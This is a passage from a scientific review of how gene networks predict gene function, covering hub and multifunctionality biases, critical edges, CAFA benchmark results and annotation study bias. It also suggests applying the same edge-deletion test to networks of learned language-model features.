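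As a similar safeguard, GeneMANIA reduces the weight of links to high-degree genes before making predictions. In an update to their earlier article, Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2013) note that developers credit this step with limiting the influence of such genes. The GeneMANIA scores in the table already reflect this adjustment.

### A network built from degrees alone

Biologists usually run an algorithm on a network rather than rank genes by degree, and the algorithm might get its results from something other than degree. To test this, Gillis and Pavlidis built artificial networks from the degrees alone and ran the same algorithms on them.

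The construction starts from a simple model in which each gene $i$ has a fixed tendency $p_i$ to turn up in interactions, whoever the partner is. The probability of a link between genes $i$ and $j$ is then $p_i p_j$, and the expected degree of gene $i$ is

$$\sum_j p_i p_j = p_i \sum_j p_j$$

The last sum is the same for every gene, so a gene's degree is proportional to its tendency to interact. The program can therefore rebuild the network that the model predicts from the real degrees. It multiplies the degrees of every pair of genes and keeps the pairs with the largest products until there are as many links as in the real network. Two genes with degrees of 100 and 50 have a product of 5,000 and will probably be linked, while two with degrees of 10 and 2 have a product of 20 and almost certainly won't be. Gillis and Pavlidis call the result an individual property network because it reflects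 properties of single genes and doesn't record which ones actually interact.

GeneMANIA predicted KEGG pathways only slightly better from the real protein interactions than from the individual property network. By contrast, a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, predicted GO functions substantially better from real coexpression than from the artificial version. But overall it classified only about 53 percent of genes correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, and it could not learn many functions from either network.

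Gillis and Pavlidis measured whether linked yeast genes have similar annotations, without using a prediction algorithm. Their similarity index divides the overlap between two genes' annotations by the number of annotations the genes have, which partly corrects for the advantage of multifunctional genes. Random pairs averaged 0.23. Linked pairs averaged 0.41 in a combination of seven published networks and 0.37 in the combined individual property networks, which are based only on degree. Degree alone therefore reproduced about three-quarters of the real network's advantage over random pairs.

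The combined figure overstates the effect in most of the seven networks and can't be used to infer the effect in a single one. By the same calculation, degree reproduced 40 to 47 percent of the advantage in five of them. The share was 78 percent in YeastNet, which its developers had tuned with GO annotations, and 86 percent in the Costanzo network.

### Disease genes

The list's AUC of 0.90 was circular, but the list also did well on targets that had not been used to build it. Gillis and Pavlidis used the same multifunctionality ranking, taken from GO, to predict which genes researchers had connected to particular diseases. GeneMANIA learned from a protein network and known genes for each disease. The ranking used neither, but it scored higher on all four diseases: 0.78 against GeneMANIA's 0.74 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.73 against 0.69 for schizophrenia, 0.73 against 0.71 for Parkinson's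 disease and 0.71 against 0.67 for autism.

The list also had an average AUC of 0.76 across 4,069 sets of genes from OMIM, a catalogue of human genetic disorders, although results varied widely between disorders. GO and the disease catalogues are not fully independent, since a gene that causes a disease attracts research and may gain GO functions as a result. Some genes may also really contribute to many diseases. In either case, a high AUC for an autism gene set is weak evidence that the method found anything specific to autism.

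An independent group tested a similar list and got a less damaging result. In *Prediction and Validation of Gene-Disease Associations*, Singh-Blom, Natarajan and colleagues (2013) compared several network methods with a list of genes ranked by how many diseases they were already connected to. The list did worst on OMIM diseases. The best method was Catapult, an algorithm trained on known gene–disease pairs to weigh different kinds of paths through the network.

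Catapult's predictions were still generic. Singh-Blom and colleagues listed its ten strongest new candidates for each of eight diseases. Almost every gene appeared on at least two lists, and the cancer gene TP53 appeared on five. They then repeated the test using only genes linked to one known disease, so that an algorithm could gain nothing by favoring genes linked to many. This time Catapult did worse than two simpler methods it had beaten before. Singh-Blom and colleagues conclude that a researcher looking for unfamiliar biology might do better with a method that scores worse on the standard test. The same concern applies to unlabeled features, which resemble little-known genes far more than TP53.

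Pavlidis and colleagues read these results as independent support for their claims. They mention the gene for the insulin receptor, which Catapult proposed as a candidate for leukemia. A biologist could probably find literature connecting the two, but the same would be true of many other pairs of heavily studied genes and diseases. The gene's high degree may explain the prediction. Singh-Blom and colleagues consider the overlap less of a problem, since a generic prediction can be correct.

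### When a higher score is weaker evidence

To test whether the links helped predict a particular function, which averages over hundreds of functions can't show, Gillis and Pavlidis generated random networks in which every gene kept its degree but had different partners. A common way to do this is to replace two links, say A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B. Each of the four genes still has as many links as before. After enough swaps, the hubs are still hubs, but their partners are largely random.

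They tested two GO functions against 1,000 such networks each. For oxygen binding (GO:0019825), the real network scored an AUC of 0.67, and fewer than one in 1,000 random networks would be expected to match it. For interactions between organisms of different species (GO:0044419), the real network scored 0.78, but roughly 35 in 1,000 random networks would do at least as well (p ≈ 0.035).

The second function has a higher AUC than oxygen binding, but its genes have high degrees on average, so a network with the correct degrees would rank them highly even if its links were wrong. The evidence that the links matter is much stronger for oxygen binding. Gillis and Pavlidis attribute nearly all of the network's performance on oxygen binding to true guilt by association.

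The p-value of 0.035 is even weaker evidence if many functions are tested. The study's main analysis covered 1,838 GO functions. If links carried no information about any of them, about 64 would reach a p-value of 0.035 or lower by chance.

The more common permutation test would not have revealed the difference. It shuffles the genes' identities, so a hub gene may end up with only two links. Degree then doesn't help predict function in the shuffled networks, their AUCs center on 0.5, and a real score of 0.78 looks highly significant. When Gillis and Pavlidis instead compared the real scores with those from degree alone, far fewer functions were significantly predictable.

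*RWRtoolkit* (2025), a package for analyzing gene networks, reports an average AUC of 0.91 for 25 sets of genes, against 0.49 in 1,000 randomly rewired networks. This gap would rule out hubs as the explanation only if the rewiring left each gene's degree unchanged.

### Why correcting for degree is difficult

Gillis and Pavlidis tried several ways of evening out the degrees before making predictions, but none removed the effect. One method keeps a link only if it is among the strongest for both genes it connects. This narrows the range of degrees, but the effect depends more on how the genes rank by degree, and that ranking stayed largely the same.

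Another approach, keeping all the correlations in a coexpression network, seemed to succeed. Weak correlations are usually discarded, which may itself create hubs. When Gillis and Pavlidis kept them, predictions from degree alone scored only 0.52 on average, while a simple voting algorithm scored 0.71.

However, an average near 0.5 can hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose degree alone scores 0.8 for one function and 0.2 for another. The mean is 0.5, but degree is informative about both functions, because a score of 0.2 means the second function's genes have unusually few links. An algorithm can learn this from the known members and favor other genes with few links. The voting algorithm best predicted the functions for which degree alone scored very high or very low. The same pattern appeared after a correction that kept only correlations stronger than expected from the two genes'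 degrees. It also appeared in a single large dataset where degree alone averaged 0.48.

This pattern doesn't prove that degree caused the good predictions. Genes that are all strongly linked to each other have high degrees because of those links. The association is then real and the degree is a by-product of it, so correcting for degree also removes some of the evidence. This is one reason to treat a degree baseline as a warning rather than a precise measure of spurious performance. Pavlidis and colleagues concede that the multifunctionality list may be too strict a control for AUC because it is the best fixed list for that measure. They suggest checking how closely an algorithm's predictions correlate with the list instead of requiring the algorithm to beat it.

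Pavlidis and colleagues point out that adding random links until every gene has the same degree would remove the usual warning sign, but the predictions could remain just as generic.

Some corrections for hub genes overcorrect. *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* (2026) predicts a protein's functions by counting how many of its neighbors have each one, then compares that count with the counts in 2,000 degree-preserving random networks. The standard comparison is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real count exceeds the random average, but z-scores favor proteins with few links. If 1 percent of proteins have a function, a protein with two neighbors that both have it gets a z-score of about 14. A protein with 200 neighbors, of which 12 have the function instead of the expected 2, gets about 7. The higher score depends on only two links, and one of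 them could be an error. The study therefore used the random networks to select candidates, but ranked them by how much signal remained beyond what chance could reasonably produce.

### Later tests

The best evidence that networks add something substantial comes from using older data to predict later annotations. In *Gene Function Prediction from Functional Association Networks*, Lehtinen, Lees and colleagues (2015) compared their new algorithm, Compass, with GeneMANIA on yeast. Both algorithms used network data from 2009 and annotations dated before 2010 to predict which genes would gain each of 760 GO functions from 2010 onward. Compass had a mean AUC of 0.83 and GeneMANIA 0.80, compared with 0.59 for ranking genes by degree and 0.57 for ranking them by multifunctionality.

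On this test, degree alone beat chance by less than a third as much as either algorithm did, compared with about two-thirds as much in the human protein network. These results support Lehtinen and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithms provide function-specific information. They also show how much of the multifunctionality list's score of 0.90 came from circularity, although the two tests used different organisms and sets of functions.

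Some of the remaining margin may not come from association, though. Lehtinen and colleagues found that annotations added soon after the cutoff were somewhat easier to predict than later ones. They suggest that the network data may have contained information that had not yet been added to GO, or that biologists may have used known links to choose their experiments. Comparison with a degree baseline would not reveal either problem.

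To avoid this, they also tested the algorithms on 45 sets of human and fly genes from more recent experiments than the network, which switched genes off and recorded the effects. Compass scored 0.65 and GeneMANIA 0.64. The comparison with degree covered only the GO functions, but if degree alone also scored 0.59 here, it would account for around 60 percent of the margin over chance.

Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, studied a related task, predicting the links themselves. For each pair of nodes, they calculated how often degree-preserving random networks linked them. This frequency depends only on the degrees in the real network, yet it reconstructed 17 of 20 biomedical networks with an AUC of at least 0.95, and STRING, a large protein network, with an AUC of 0.80. The specific connections mattered too, because four of five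 standard measures for predicting links did better on the real STRING network than on rewired versions. The exception was the product of the two nodes' degrees, which this rewiring cannot change.

Zietz and colleagues then used the degrees in STRING, which draws partly on published literature, to predict links in a protein network from systematic experiments. The AUC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Degrees in the two networks differ, in part because researchers have studied some proteins much more than others. A prediction that relies on degree can therefore do well in cross-validation within one network but fail on data collected another way.

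*Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow* (Kersting, Bucheron and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test. It concerns disease modules, groups of genes that an algorithm builds by starting from known disease genes and adding others from the network. The paper cites a 2021 study by Lazareva and colleagues, which found that most such algorithms produced modules that were no more meaningful on real networks than on random networks in which each gene kept its number of connections. Kersting and colleagues ran six algorithms on 50 combinations of diseases and protein networks, rewired each network, and measured how much the modules changed.

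The median overlap between the original and rewired modules was below 0.3 (1 means identical), so none of the six algorithms relied on degree alone. For three of them, the dependence on degree grew significantly with network size.

This result is compatible with Lazareva and colleagues' finding, because a module can change completely without getting worse. The rewiring test shows that the links influence which genes an algorithm adds, but not that they improve the selection. Kersting and colleagues also compared modules after removing the known disease genes that each algorithm had started from. For five of the six algorithms, the added genes no longer grouped by disease, which gives reason to doubt that the links improve the selection. The exception was DOMINO, which was also the least dependent on degree. Even its modules for the same disease overlapped little from one network to another.

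### The top of the ranking

A method can have a high AUC even if its top candidates are poor, so Gillis and Pavlidis repeated their analysis of protein interactions with measures that emphasize the top of the list. On a version of AUC that stops at the fiftieth wrong gene, the network scored 0.64 and ranking genes by degree alone scored 0.58. An average of 3.8 percent of GeneMANIA's top 50 genes for each function were correct, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. A multifunctionality list optimized for this measure reached 4.7 percent, but it again had an advantage because it was derived from the annotations being tested.

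The network's advantage was clearer in the area under the precision-recall curve, where GeneMANIA averaged 0.10 and the multifunctionality list 0.037. *State of the interactomes* calculates a baseline on this measure for each network by ranking genes by degree, so at least one major evaluation now includes the control that Gillis and Pavlidis called for.

Pavlidis and colleagues argue that precision-recall measures tend to obscure the effect of hubs rather than remove it. Ranking a single correct gene first can sharply raise the area under the precision-recall curve, and one link between two multifunctional genes may put a correct gene first for many functions. The network's larger lead on this measure could therefore depend on very few of its links.

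## How a few edges carry most of a gene network's apparent information

To find out how many links, or edges, a prediction depends on, Gillis and Pavlidis deleted the edges of an entire yeast network one at a time and repeated the test in *“Guilt by Association” Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*. For most functions, deleting a single edge made the prediction much worse. A few hundred edges predicted function better than the other 72,000 combined.

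### Average precision

Gillis and Pavlidis scored their predictions by average precision, which is closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve. An algorithm ranks all genes for a function. At each gene that really has the function, the researcher calculates the precision, meaning the share of genes from the top down to that point that are correct, and then averages these values. If $k$ genes have the function and the $i$-th of them from the top is at rank $r_i$, then

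$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

Suppose two of 6,000 genes have a given function, and an algorithm ranks them 1st and 50th. The precision is 1 at the first gene and 2/50 at the second, so the average precision is 0.52. If the gene in first place falls to 100th, the average precision drops to 0.02, while the AUC only drops from 0.996 to 0.988.

Average precision depends heavily on the top of the list, so it shows the effect of a single edge clearly, but it also tends to make information look concentrated in a few edges. Gillis and Pavlidis report that their findings also hold for AUC, but that the influence of node degree on AUC makes the effect of single edges harder to isolate.

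### Critical and exceptional edges

A critical edge carries most of a network's information about one function, so the network predicts that function poorly without it. An exceptional edge is critical for many functions. Both are matters of degree. In much of their analysis, Gillis and Pavlidis call an edge critical if deleting it changes performance on at least one function by 10 percent.

In a hypothetical network, only genes A and B have function F. A is linked only to B. B is also linked to C and to several well-connected genes, and C's only other link is to D.

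In cross-validation, a researcher hides A's label and scores each gene by the fraction of its neighbors that have F. A's only neighbor, B, has F, so A scores 1. C scores 0.5 because one of its two neighbors has F, and the well-connected genes score less. A therefore ranks first, which is correct. Without the edge between A and B, A would have no neighbors and would fall to the bottom of the list, so this edge is critical for F.

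The edge between C and D matters too, although neither gene has F. Without it, C's only neighbor would be B, and C would tie with A for first place. An edge can thus be critical because it is evidence that a gene lacks a function.

Suppose A and B share fifty functions instead of one. The edge between them could rank A first for all fifty, and the network would get a good average score even though it contained useful information about only two genes. Edges between multifunctional genes are therefore the most likely to be exceptional.

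### Twenty-three edges against 4.5 million

Gillis and Pavlidis first tested how few edges could produce a good score. They built artificial mouse gene networks by linking the pairs of genes that shared the most GO functions, with a correction to avoid using the same functions repeatedly. With 100 edges among 181 genes, the mean average precision across functions was about 0.09, compared with an expected 0.002 for random edges.

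A carefully assembled mouse network with 4.5 million edges scored 0.047. An artificial network matched that score with only 23 edges among 45 genes.

Gillis and Pavlidis chose the edges of the artificial networks using the same annotations that they then predicted. Their result shows that a network can score 0.047 even if it contains no information about more than 99 percent of mouse genes, but it does not show that the real network works this way.

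Other evidence suggests that it partly does. The large network combines ten separate ones, built from data such as gene activity, protein interactions and sequence patterns. Those containing more of the 100 artificial edges predicted function better, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because larger networks would contain more of these edges by chance and might do better for other reasons. But the best-performing network contained 26 of them, and removing those 26, only 0.004 percent of its edges, lowered its mean average precision by 15 percent.

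### Deleting every edge in a yeast network

The yeast network combined five published networks and had 72,481 edges, few enough to test every one. Gillis and Pavlidis deleted each edge in turn, ran the full cross-validation for 1,746 GO functions, and then restored it. This produced nearly 127 million values of average precision.

Most deletions made almost no difference to any given function, but a few had a drastic effect. The genes that help yeast cells make polysaccharides, for example, have 27 edges among themselves and more than 1,200 to other genes. The network predicted this function with an average precision of 0.057, far above chance and high enough to be useful to a biologist. Most of that precision came from a single edge, which was one gene's only link to another gene in the group.

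Averaged over all functions, the most critical edge accounted for 39 percent of performance. This average includes functions for which the effect exceeded 100 percent because deleting the edge pushed the score below chance. Suppose chance gives 0.005, the full network gives 0.006, and deleting an edge lowers the score to 0.003. The loss is three times the original margin over chance, or 300 percent, even though the full network barely beat chance. Capping effects at 100 percent gives an average of 24 percent, which is a better guide and still very high for one edge in 72,481.

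Many functions shared the same most critical edge, and just 100 edges were the most critical for about a third of the functions. Gillis and Pavlidis then ranked edges by their average effect across all functions. The top 350 predicted function better than the remaining 72,131, but this comparison favors the 350 because the researchers selected them for their effect on the same annotations. At the 10 percent threshold, 4,870 edges, or about 7 percent, were critical for at least one function. Removing all of them eliminated most, but not all, of the network's performance.

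A human protein network gave a similar result. For the 1,475 functions it predicted appreciably better than chance, the most critical edge accounted for 44 percent of performance on average. But when Gillis and Pavlidis matched human genes to their yeast counterparts, edges that were critical in one species were no more likely than other edges to be critical in the second (r = −0.02). If critical edges reflected basic facts about how cells work, we would expect at least some agreement between species.

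Chance can produce the same pattern. Gillis and Pavlidis simulated 100,000 random networks of 1,000 genes each, using randomly chosen groups of 20 genes to stand in for functions. Only 876 networks scored more than three standard deviations above the mean. The 24 edges that recurred most often in those networks were enough alone to pass the same threshold. These edges tended to join genes that belonged to the same random groups. A random network is much more likely to get a high score from a few edges that each raise it a lot than from many edges that each raise it a little.

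Two of the yeast networks had fewer functions with a critical edge, but neither result is good evidence that information is spread across many edges. YeastNet was tuned with GO annotations, so it partly contained the answers. In the Costanzo network, only 3 percent of functions were appreciably predictable, so there was little information to concentrate in a few edges. Interpreting deletion results therefore requires considering both the prediction score and how the network was built.

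### Why a good score says little about new genes

Cross-validation tests only genes with known functions, and predictions for other genes depend on different edges. In the polysaccharide example, most of the score comes from an edge between two genes that biologists had already annotated, so that edge can't point to a new gene. New candidates would come from the roughly 1,200 edges that lead out of the group, and the good score is almost no evidence about those.

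When the score depends on one critical edge, the sample size is effectively one, so a researcher can't expect similar edges to be informative too, as they could if hundreds of edges had each contributed a little. Pavlidis and colleagues make the same point about experiments. If a laboratory confirms a few predictions, this may show only that the network contained a few good pieces of information, not that the method works in general.

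A function would be a better candidate for new predictions if the network recovered it well without depending mainly on a single edge. Gillis and Pavlidis looked for such functions and found very few. Functions with no critical edge usually lacked one because the network could not predict them at all.

When Gillis and Pavlidis replaced the yeast network with one based directly on the similarity of genes' GO annotations, neighbor voting reached a mean average precision of 0.65. The test is circular, because the network is built from the annotations being predicted, but it shows that neighbor voting can use widely distributed information when a network contains it, so the method was not the obstacle with the original network.

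### Protein complexes

Protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together and work as a unit, were the clear exception. The 91 GO terms for complexes had a mean average precision of 0.33, many times higher than is typical for other functions.

Members of a complex tend to be linked to most of the other members. A complex of ten proteins with every possible link has 45 edges, and each protein has nine neighbors in the group. Deleting one edge leaves two proteins with eight, which makes little difference to the vote. If biologists had overlooked one of the ten, its nine links to the others would be strong evidence that it belonged.

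This success does not extend far beyond the group. An edge within a complex is evidence of membership, but an edge from a member to an outside protein might mean that the protein regulates the complex, or that it binds one member for an unrelated reason. Good recovery of complexes therefore doesn't justify trusting predictions about genes with one or two links to them, or about other kinds of function. Gillis and Pavlidis recommend reporting results for complexes separately.

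### What experts do differently

Gillis and Pavlidis do not reject guilt by association as a principle. A biologist who studies one gene can choose conditions relevant to the function, check each association and discard the spurious ones. But large networks combine data collected for many purposes, and most of their edges are useless or misleading for any given function. In their 2013 update, Pavlidis and colleagues object to readers who took their work to mean the inference is useless, and say the difficulty is knowing when and how it works.

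The update describes two projects that did find new genes. To find genes that affect lifespan in a roundworm, Tacutu and colleagues started from 205 known ones and tested 374 of their network neighbors that are essential for development. About 5 percent affected lifespan, compared with 2.4 percent of essential genes in general and about 0.5 percent of genes in screens of the whole genome. Choosing essential genes, which were already known to be good candidates, therefore raised the success rate about fivefold, and using the network roughly doubled it again.

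Putnam and colleagues looked for yeast genes that keep the genome stable. They chose candidates using patterns of genetic interaction and, apparently, manual selection, and 40 percent of the 87 genes they tested had a detectable effect. This rate is impressive, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the network and how much from the researchers' judgment.

### Predictions made before the answers existed

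Collecting predictions before anyone knows the answers is one way to avoid the limits of cross-validation. CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, has done this in repeated rounds since 2010. The organizers release a large set of proteins, and teams submit the GO functions they predict for each. After several months, the organizers score the predictions on the proteins that have since gained experimental annotations.

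Gillis and Pavlidis (2013), in *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment*, independently analyzed the first round. They obtained predictions from 16 of the 56 competing algorithms and added two standard methods based on sequence similarity. One was BLAST, which here copied functions from the protein with the most similar sequence. Their baseline, Prevalence, gives every protein the same list of functions, scored by how common each function is. The table shows the results for GO's biological processes.

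| Predictor | Original CAFA score | Mean AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| BLAST | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Average of the 18 methods | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| All 18 methods combined | 0.40 | 0.77 |

By the original CAFA score, only three of the 18 methods beat Prevalence, which gives every protein the same list of functions. That score is calculated one protein at a time and gives credit for very general functions, which Prevalence always includes. AUC is calculated one function at a time and measures how well a method ranks the proteins that have the function above those that don't, so an identical list for every protein scores exactly 0.5. BLAST was the best single method by AUC, but the organizers' own report concluded that the top algorithms considerably outperformed it. Gillis and Pavlidis attribute the disagreement to the choice of score.

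On average, 7.6 percent of an algorithm's predictions were more specific than the best one Prevalence ever made, and no algorithm exceeded 15 percent. The evidence for each of the ten most informative correct predictions had been available before the competition began, in one case since 1982, but curators had not added it to GO. New annotations therefore did not always reflect new knowledge. For molecular functions, a team could have tied with the best algorithm on informative predictions by submitting the annotations that GO already listed on weaker evidence.

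The third round addressed this by adding laboratory screens. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that disabled genes across the genomes of a fungus and a bacterium and checked whether each organism could still form a biofilm, a dense colony attached to a surface. The results do not depend on which genes curators find interesting. In the fungus, 245 genes were necessary for forming a biofilm, and only five of them were already annotated with that function.

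No competing method exceeded an AUC of 0.60 for biofilm formation in either species. In the bacterium, a simple baseline outperformed all of them, both on biofilm formation and on motility, the ability to move. It scored each gene by how closely its activity tracked that of genes known to have the function, which is nearly the simplest form of guilt by association. The more elaborate methods mostly relied on sequence. These results support using neighbors, although they cover only two functions in one bacterium. None of the baselines ranked genes by degree, so hubs may explain part of the baseline's advantage.

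Later rounds show clear progress. Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026), in *On the state of protein function prediction*, describe the fourth, which compared 148 methods after a five-year wait. Predictions had improved since the second round for all three branches of GO, but they were weaker for proteins that already had some experimental annotations and later gained more of the same kind. De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, found higher accuracy in the fifth round than any earlier method had reached. They also tested performance on a strict set of unpublished annotations, which addresses the problem of old knowledge more directly. Friedberg (2025), in *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*, announced the opening of the sixth round in October 2025.

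*LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer server that runs the same kind of test continuously, storing prediction programs and scoring them whenever new annotations appear. Its baselines include the frequency of each function and the existing annotations without experimental support, the two controls that were so revealing in the first round. Partly annotated proteins remain difficult here too. *PROTEA fullgo* reports that the leading method scores 0.215 on them, compared with 0.477 on proteins with no previous experimental annotations.

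De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues attribute this progress to protein language models, predicted three-dimensional structures and the growing number of experimental annotations. Better predictions from a protein's own sequence and structure are not evidence that its network neighbors are informative.

### The same test for a feature network

Researchers could adapt the deletion test to a network of learned features with few changes. They would run cross-validation on features whose labels they trust and calculate the average precision for each label. Then they would delete one edge, recalculate, restore the edge and repeat with the next one. With simple neighbor voting, each recalculation takes little compute because deleting the edge between two features changes only those two features' scores.

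The main result for each label is the largest share of the network's margin over chance that a single edge accounts for, capped at 100 percent. Suppose a network recovers the label "chemistry" with an average precision of 0.30, where chance would give about 0.001. If deleting the edge between two features for benzene lowers the precision to 0.18, that edge accounts for about 40 percent of the margin. Both features already have labels, so the edge doesn't help infer the meaning of an unlabeled feature. Counting how many labels each edge is critical for is also useful, because an edge that matters for dozens of labels probably joins two very general features.

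Near-copies, like those that Balcells and colleagues found in adjacent layers of GPT-2, are the most likely source of critical edges. A network that links such pairs will recover their labels easily, but the high score would be little evidence that the method works for the many features without a near-copy. Deleting one edge at a time can miss this problem when a feature has copies in several layers, as the one for panic does, because most copies would still have another copy as a neighbor. Researchers should therefore also delete all edges between near-copies at once and see how much of the score remains.

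Some groups of features may behave like protein complexes. If seven features for the days of the week are all strongly linked to one another, deleting any one link will not matter, and an unlabeled feature strongly linked to all seven probably belongs with them. A feature linked only to "Monday" might instead concern work schedules. The group's good score would not help determine whether that feature belongs, even if researchers had confirmed the group's meaning by steering the model with it.

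For networks too large to test exhaustively, Gillis and Pavlidis suggest a shortcut. Edges to hubs are less likely to be critical, because losing one of a hundred neighbors matters less than losing an only neighbor. They removed half of the edges in their yeast and human networks, starting with those of the best-connected genes, and the predictions hardly got worse. They take such a result as a sign that a small fraction of edges holds most of the information. It could also mean that many edges carry the same information, as they do within a complex. A researcher still needs to delete some of the remaining edges to tell which explanation is right.

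It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on a feature network. The closest experiments described so far don't show how many edges label recovery depends on, because Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues removed all the links from their token graphs at once, and Balcells and colleagues removed features rather than edges.

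## Bias in the labels of genes and of model features

Cross-validation and edge deletion both treat the known labels as correct and complete, but in genomics the labels have errors and gaps. Biologists have studied some genes for decades and others hardly at all, and this has shaped both the annotations and the networks that researchers use to predict them. A language model usually writes the labels for model features, so those labels have different faults, but they can distort a neighbor vote in similar ways.

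### How well-known genes become better known

*Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) describes how the imbalance sustains itself. A large experiment often produces a list of hundreds of genes that behave differently in, for example, diseased tissue. Researchers look up these genes in GO, find functions that many of them share, and plan further experiments on the genes annotated with those functions. This excludes genes without annotations, no matter how strongly they responded. The new experiments then add annotations to the genes that already had them.

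The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly annotations are spread across genes. It is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 if a single gene has nearly all of them. For human genes in the Gene Ontology (GO), it rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. The rise most closely matched simulations in which new annotations went increasingly to genes that had started with many.

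These figures cover only genes with at least one annotation, a group that grew from 9,664 to 17,314. If the rest of the roughly 20,700 protein-coding genes counted as zeros, the coefficient would be about 0.65 for 2001 and 0.56 for 2017. Many more genes had annotations by 2017, but the annotations were spread less equally among those genes than in 2001.

*A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) followed human proteins from 2013 to 2022 and found that inequality remained high. Its results support only part of the loop. The attention a protein had received by 2013 strongly predicted how much more it would receive (a rank correlation of 0.94). But it barely predicted how much information about the protein's function biologists would add to GO, with correlations of 0.11 for molecular functions and 0.05 for biological processes.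 Proteins with the most informative annotations in 2013 tended to gain less than others.

One reason is that many papers mention a protein without reporting a new function. Another is that curators take a median of four years to enter an experimental finding into GO, so some of the decade's research may not be in the database yet.

*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) reports that large experiments often detect little-studied genes, but that researchers shift their attention to better-known ones when they summarize and write up their results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found the same preference only months into research on the disease. Papers had largely ignored the human genes that genome-wide experiments pointed to, unless those genes were already well studied.

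### Hubs that come from repeated testing

Uneven attention to genes also affects the networks. Across the 45 human networks in *State of the interactomes*, at least one network reports a link for 80 percent of the possible pairs among the 266 most cited genes (about 28,000 pairs). Among 480 genes with a single citation each, the share is 0.1 percent (about 115 pairs).

Some of this difference is technical, because experiments detect abundant proteins more easily. The correlation between the number of networks that include a gene and the gene's citations fell from 0.80 to 0.59 after adjusting for the gene's activity and the abundance of its protein.

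Many experiments use one protein as bait and record which other proteins attach to it. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) combined more than 40,000 studies and found a correlation of 0.57 between how often a protein had served as bait and how many partners were recorded for it. Repeated testing can find more true partners, but it also accumulates errors.

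A simulation of 16,777 proteins that never interact showed what errors alone could produce. Each protein was used as bait as often as it had been in real laboratories, and each round falsely reported one in 1,700 of the proteins tested as a partner. At that rate, a protein gets about 10 false partners after one round as bait and about 960 after a hundred. Every link in the resulting network was false, but the network looked much like a real one, with a few large hubs and many proteins with few links.

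The simulation shows that a network can have hubs without any biological cause, but not that the hubs in real data are false. Blumenthal and colleagues also tried three ways of correcting real data for bait use. In the uncorrected network, the top 50 hubs included unusually many cancer genes, and this pattern disappeared under all three corrections. An earlier study, *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* (2015), also disputed the common finding that cancer proteins have more partners than others. However, the three corrections produced different sets of hubs, so researchers can show that the bias exists but cannot yet remove it reliably.

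Study bias could also explain the link between degree and multifunctionality, the weighted count of a gene's functions. Researchers record more partners and more functions for genes they study heavily, so the two numbers would rise together even if neither reflected how much a gene does.

### Testing predictions against the Gene Ontology

Pavlidis and colleagues argued in 2013 that these problems make GO a poor reference for testing predictions. Some researchers use GO to build better networks, others use networks to improve GO, and algorithm developers treat both as correct. GO and the networks also often draw on the same publications. Suppose a paper reports that protein A binds protein B during DNA repair. One database records the link, and GO records that both proteins take part in DNA repair. If a researcher hides A's annotation and uses the network to recover it from B, the prediction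 only repeats what the paper already reported.

They call this information retrieval. It can be useful, but it is not the same as discovering a new function, and test scores don't distinguish between the two. They consider testing methods on GO "a waste of time", partly because GO is so easily confounded with the data behind the predictions. In their view, the first CAFA round mainly tested which proteins curators would annotate, and with which terms. They add that using such predictions in practice would strengthen GO's existing biases.

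The circularity does not seem to determine which networks perform best. *State of the interactomes* repeated its test on disease genes from studies published after July 2023, too late for text mining to have added their findings to any of the networks. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.84 between the old and new rankings for genetic studies. However, this comparison covers only the order of the networks, so all of their scores could still be too high.

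### Do some genes really do more?

The imbalance may partly reflect real differences between genes. If many processes depend on a gene, biologists have more to discover about it, and its many annotations and links could be accurate.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found some support for this. Compared with the least studied genes, the most studied were about three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as sensitivity to mutations that disable them, but received about 13 times as much attention. History also mattered, as the 16 percent of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. This doesn't entirely rule out importance as the cause, since genes with large effects may have been easier to find early.

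Pandey, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, studied about 650 genes that are highly active in the brain and much less active elsewhere. How much neuroscientists had written about a gene was unrelated to its number of partners in coexpression networks. These networks are built from measurements of all genes at once, so a famous gene does not get extra tests. The clearest difference between well-studied and neglected genes was the date of discovery, with a median of 1988 for the well-studied genes and 2002 for the neglected ones. However, the 100 best-studied genes had an average of 4.7 known protein domains (distinct structural or functional parts), compared with 2.0 for the 100 least studied. The best-studied genes may therefore be more versatile, or biologists may have catalogued their parts more thoroughly.

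*Protein–protein interaction network architecture of human polygenic traits* (2026) reports that genes associated with human traits have more interactions than random genes, even when the network contains only physical interactions, and concludes that annotation bias does not drive the result. Excluding links that come from text mining removes one source of bias, but the number of physical interactions recorded for a protein can still depend on how often laboratories used it as bait.

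A better way to separate the two explanations is to give every gene the same tests. Large mouse projects do this by disabling one gene at a time and checking each line of mice for a wide range of effects. *Predicting human disease mutations and identifying drug targets* (2019) explains that these projects apply standard procedures to well-known and unexplored genes alike, whereas individual laboratories tend to look only for the effects they expect.

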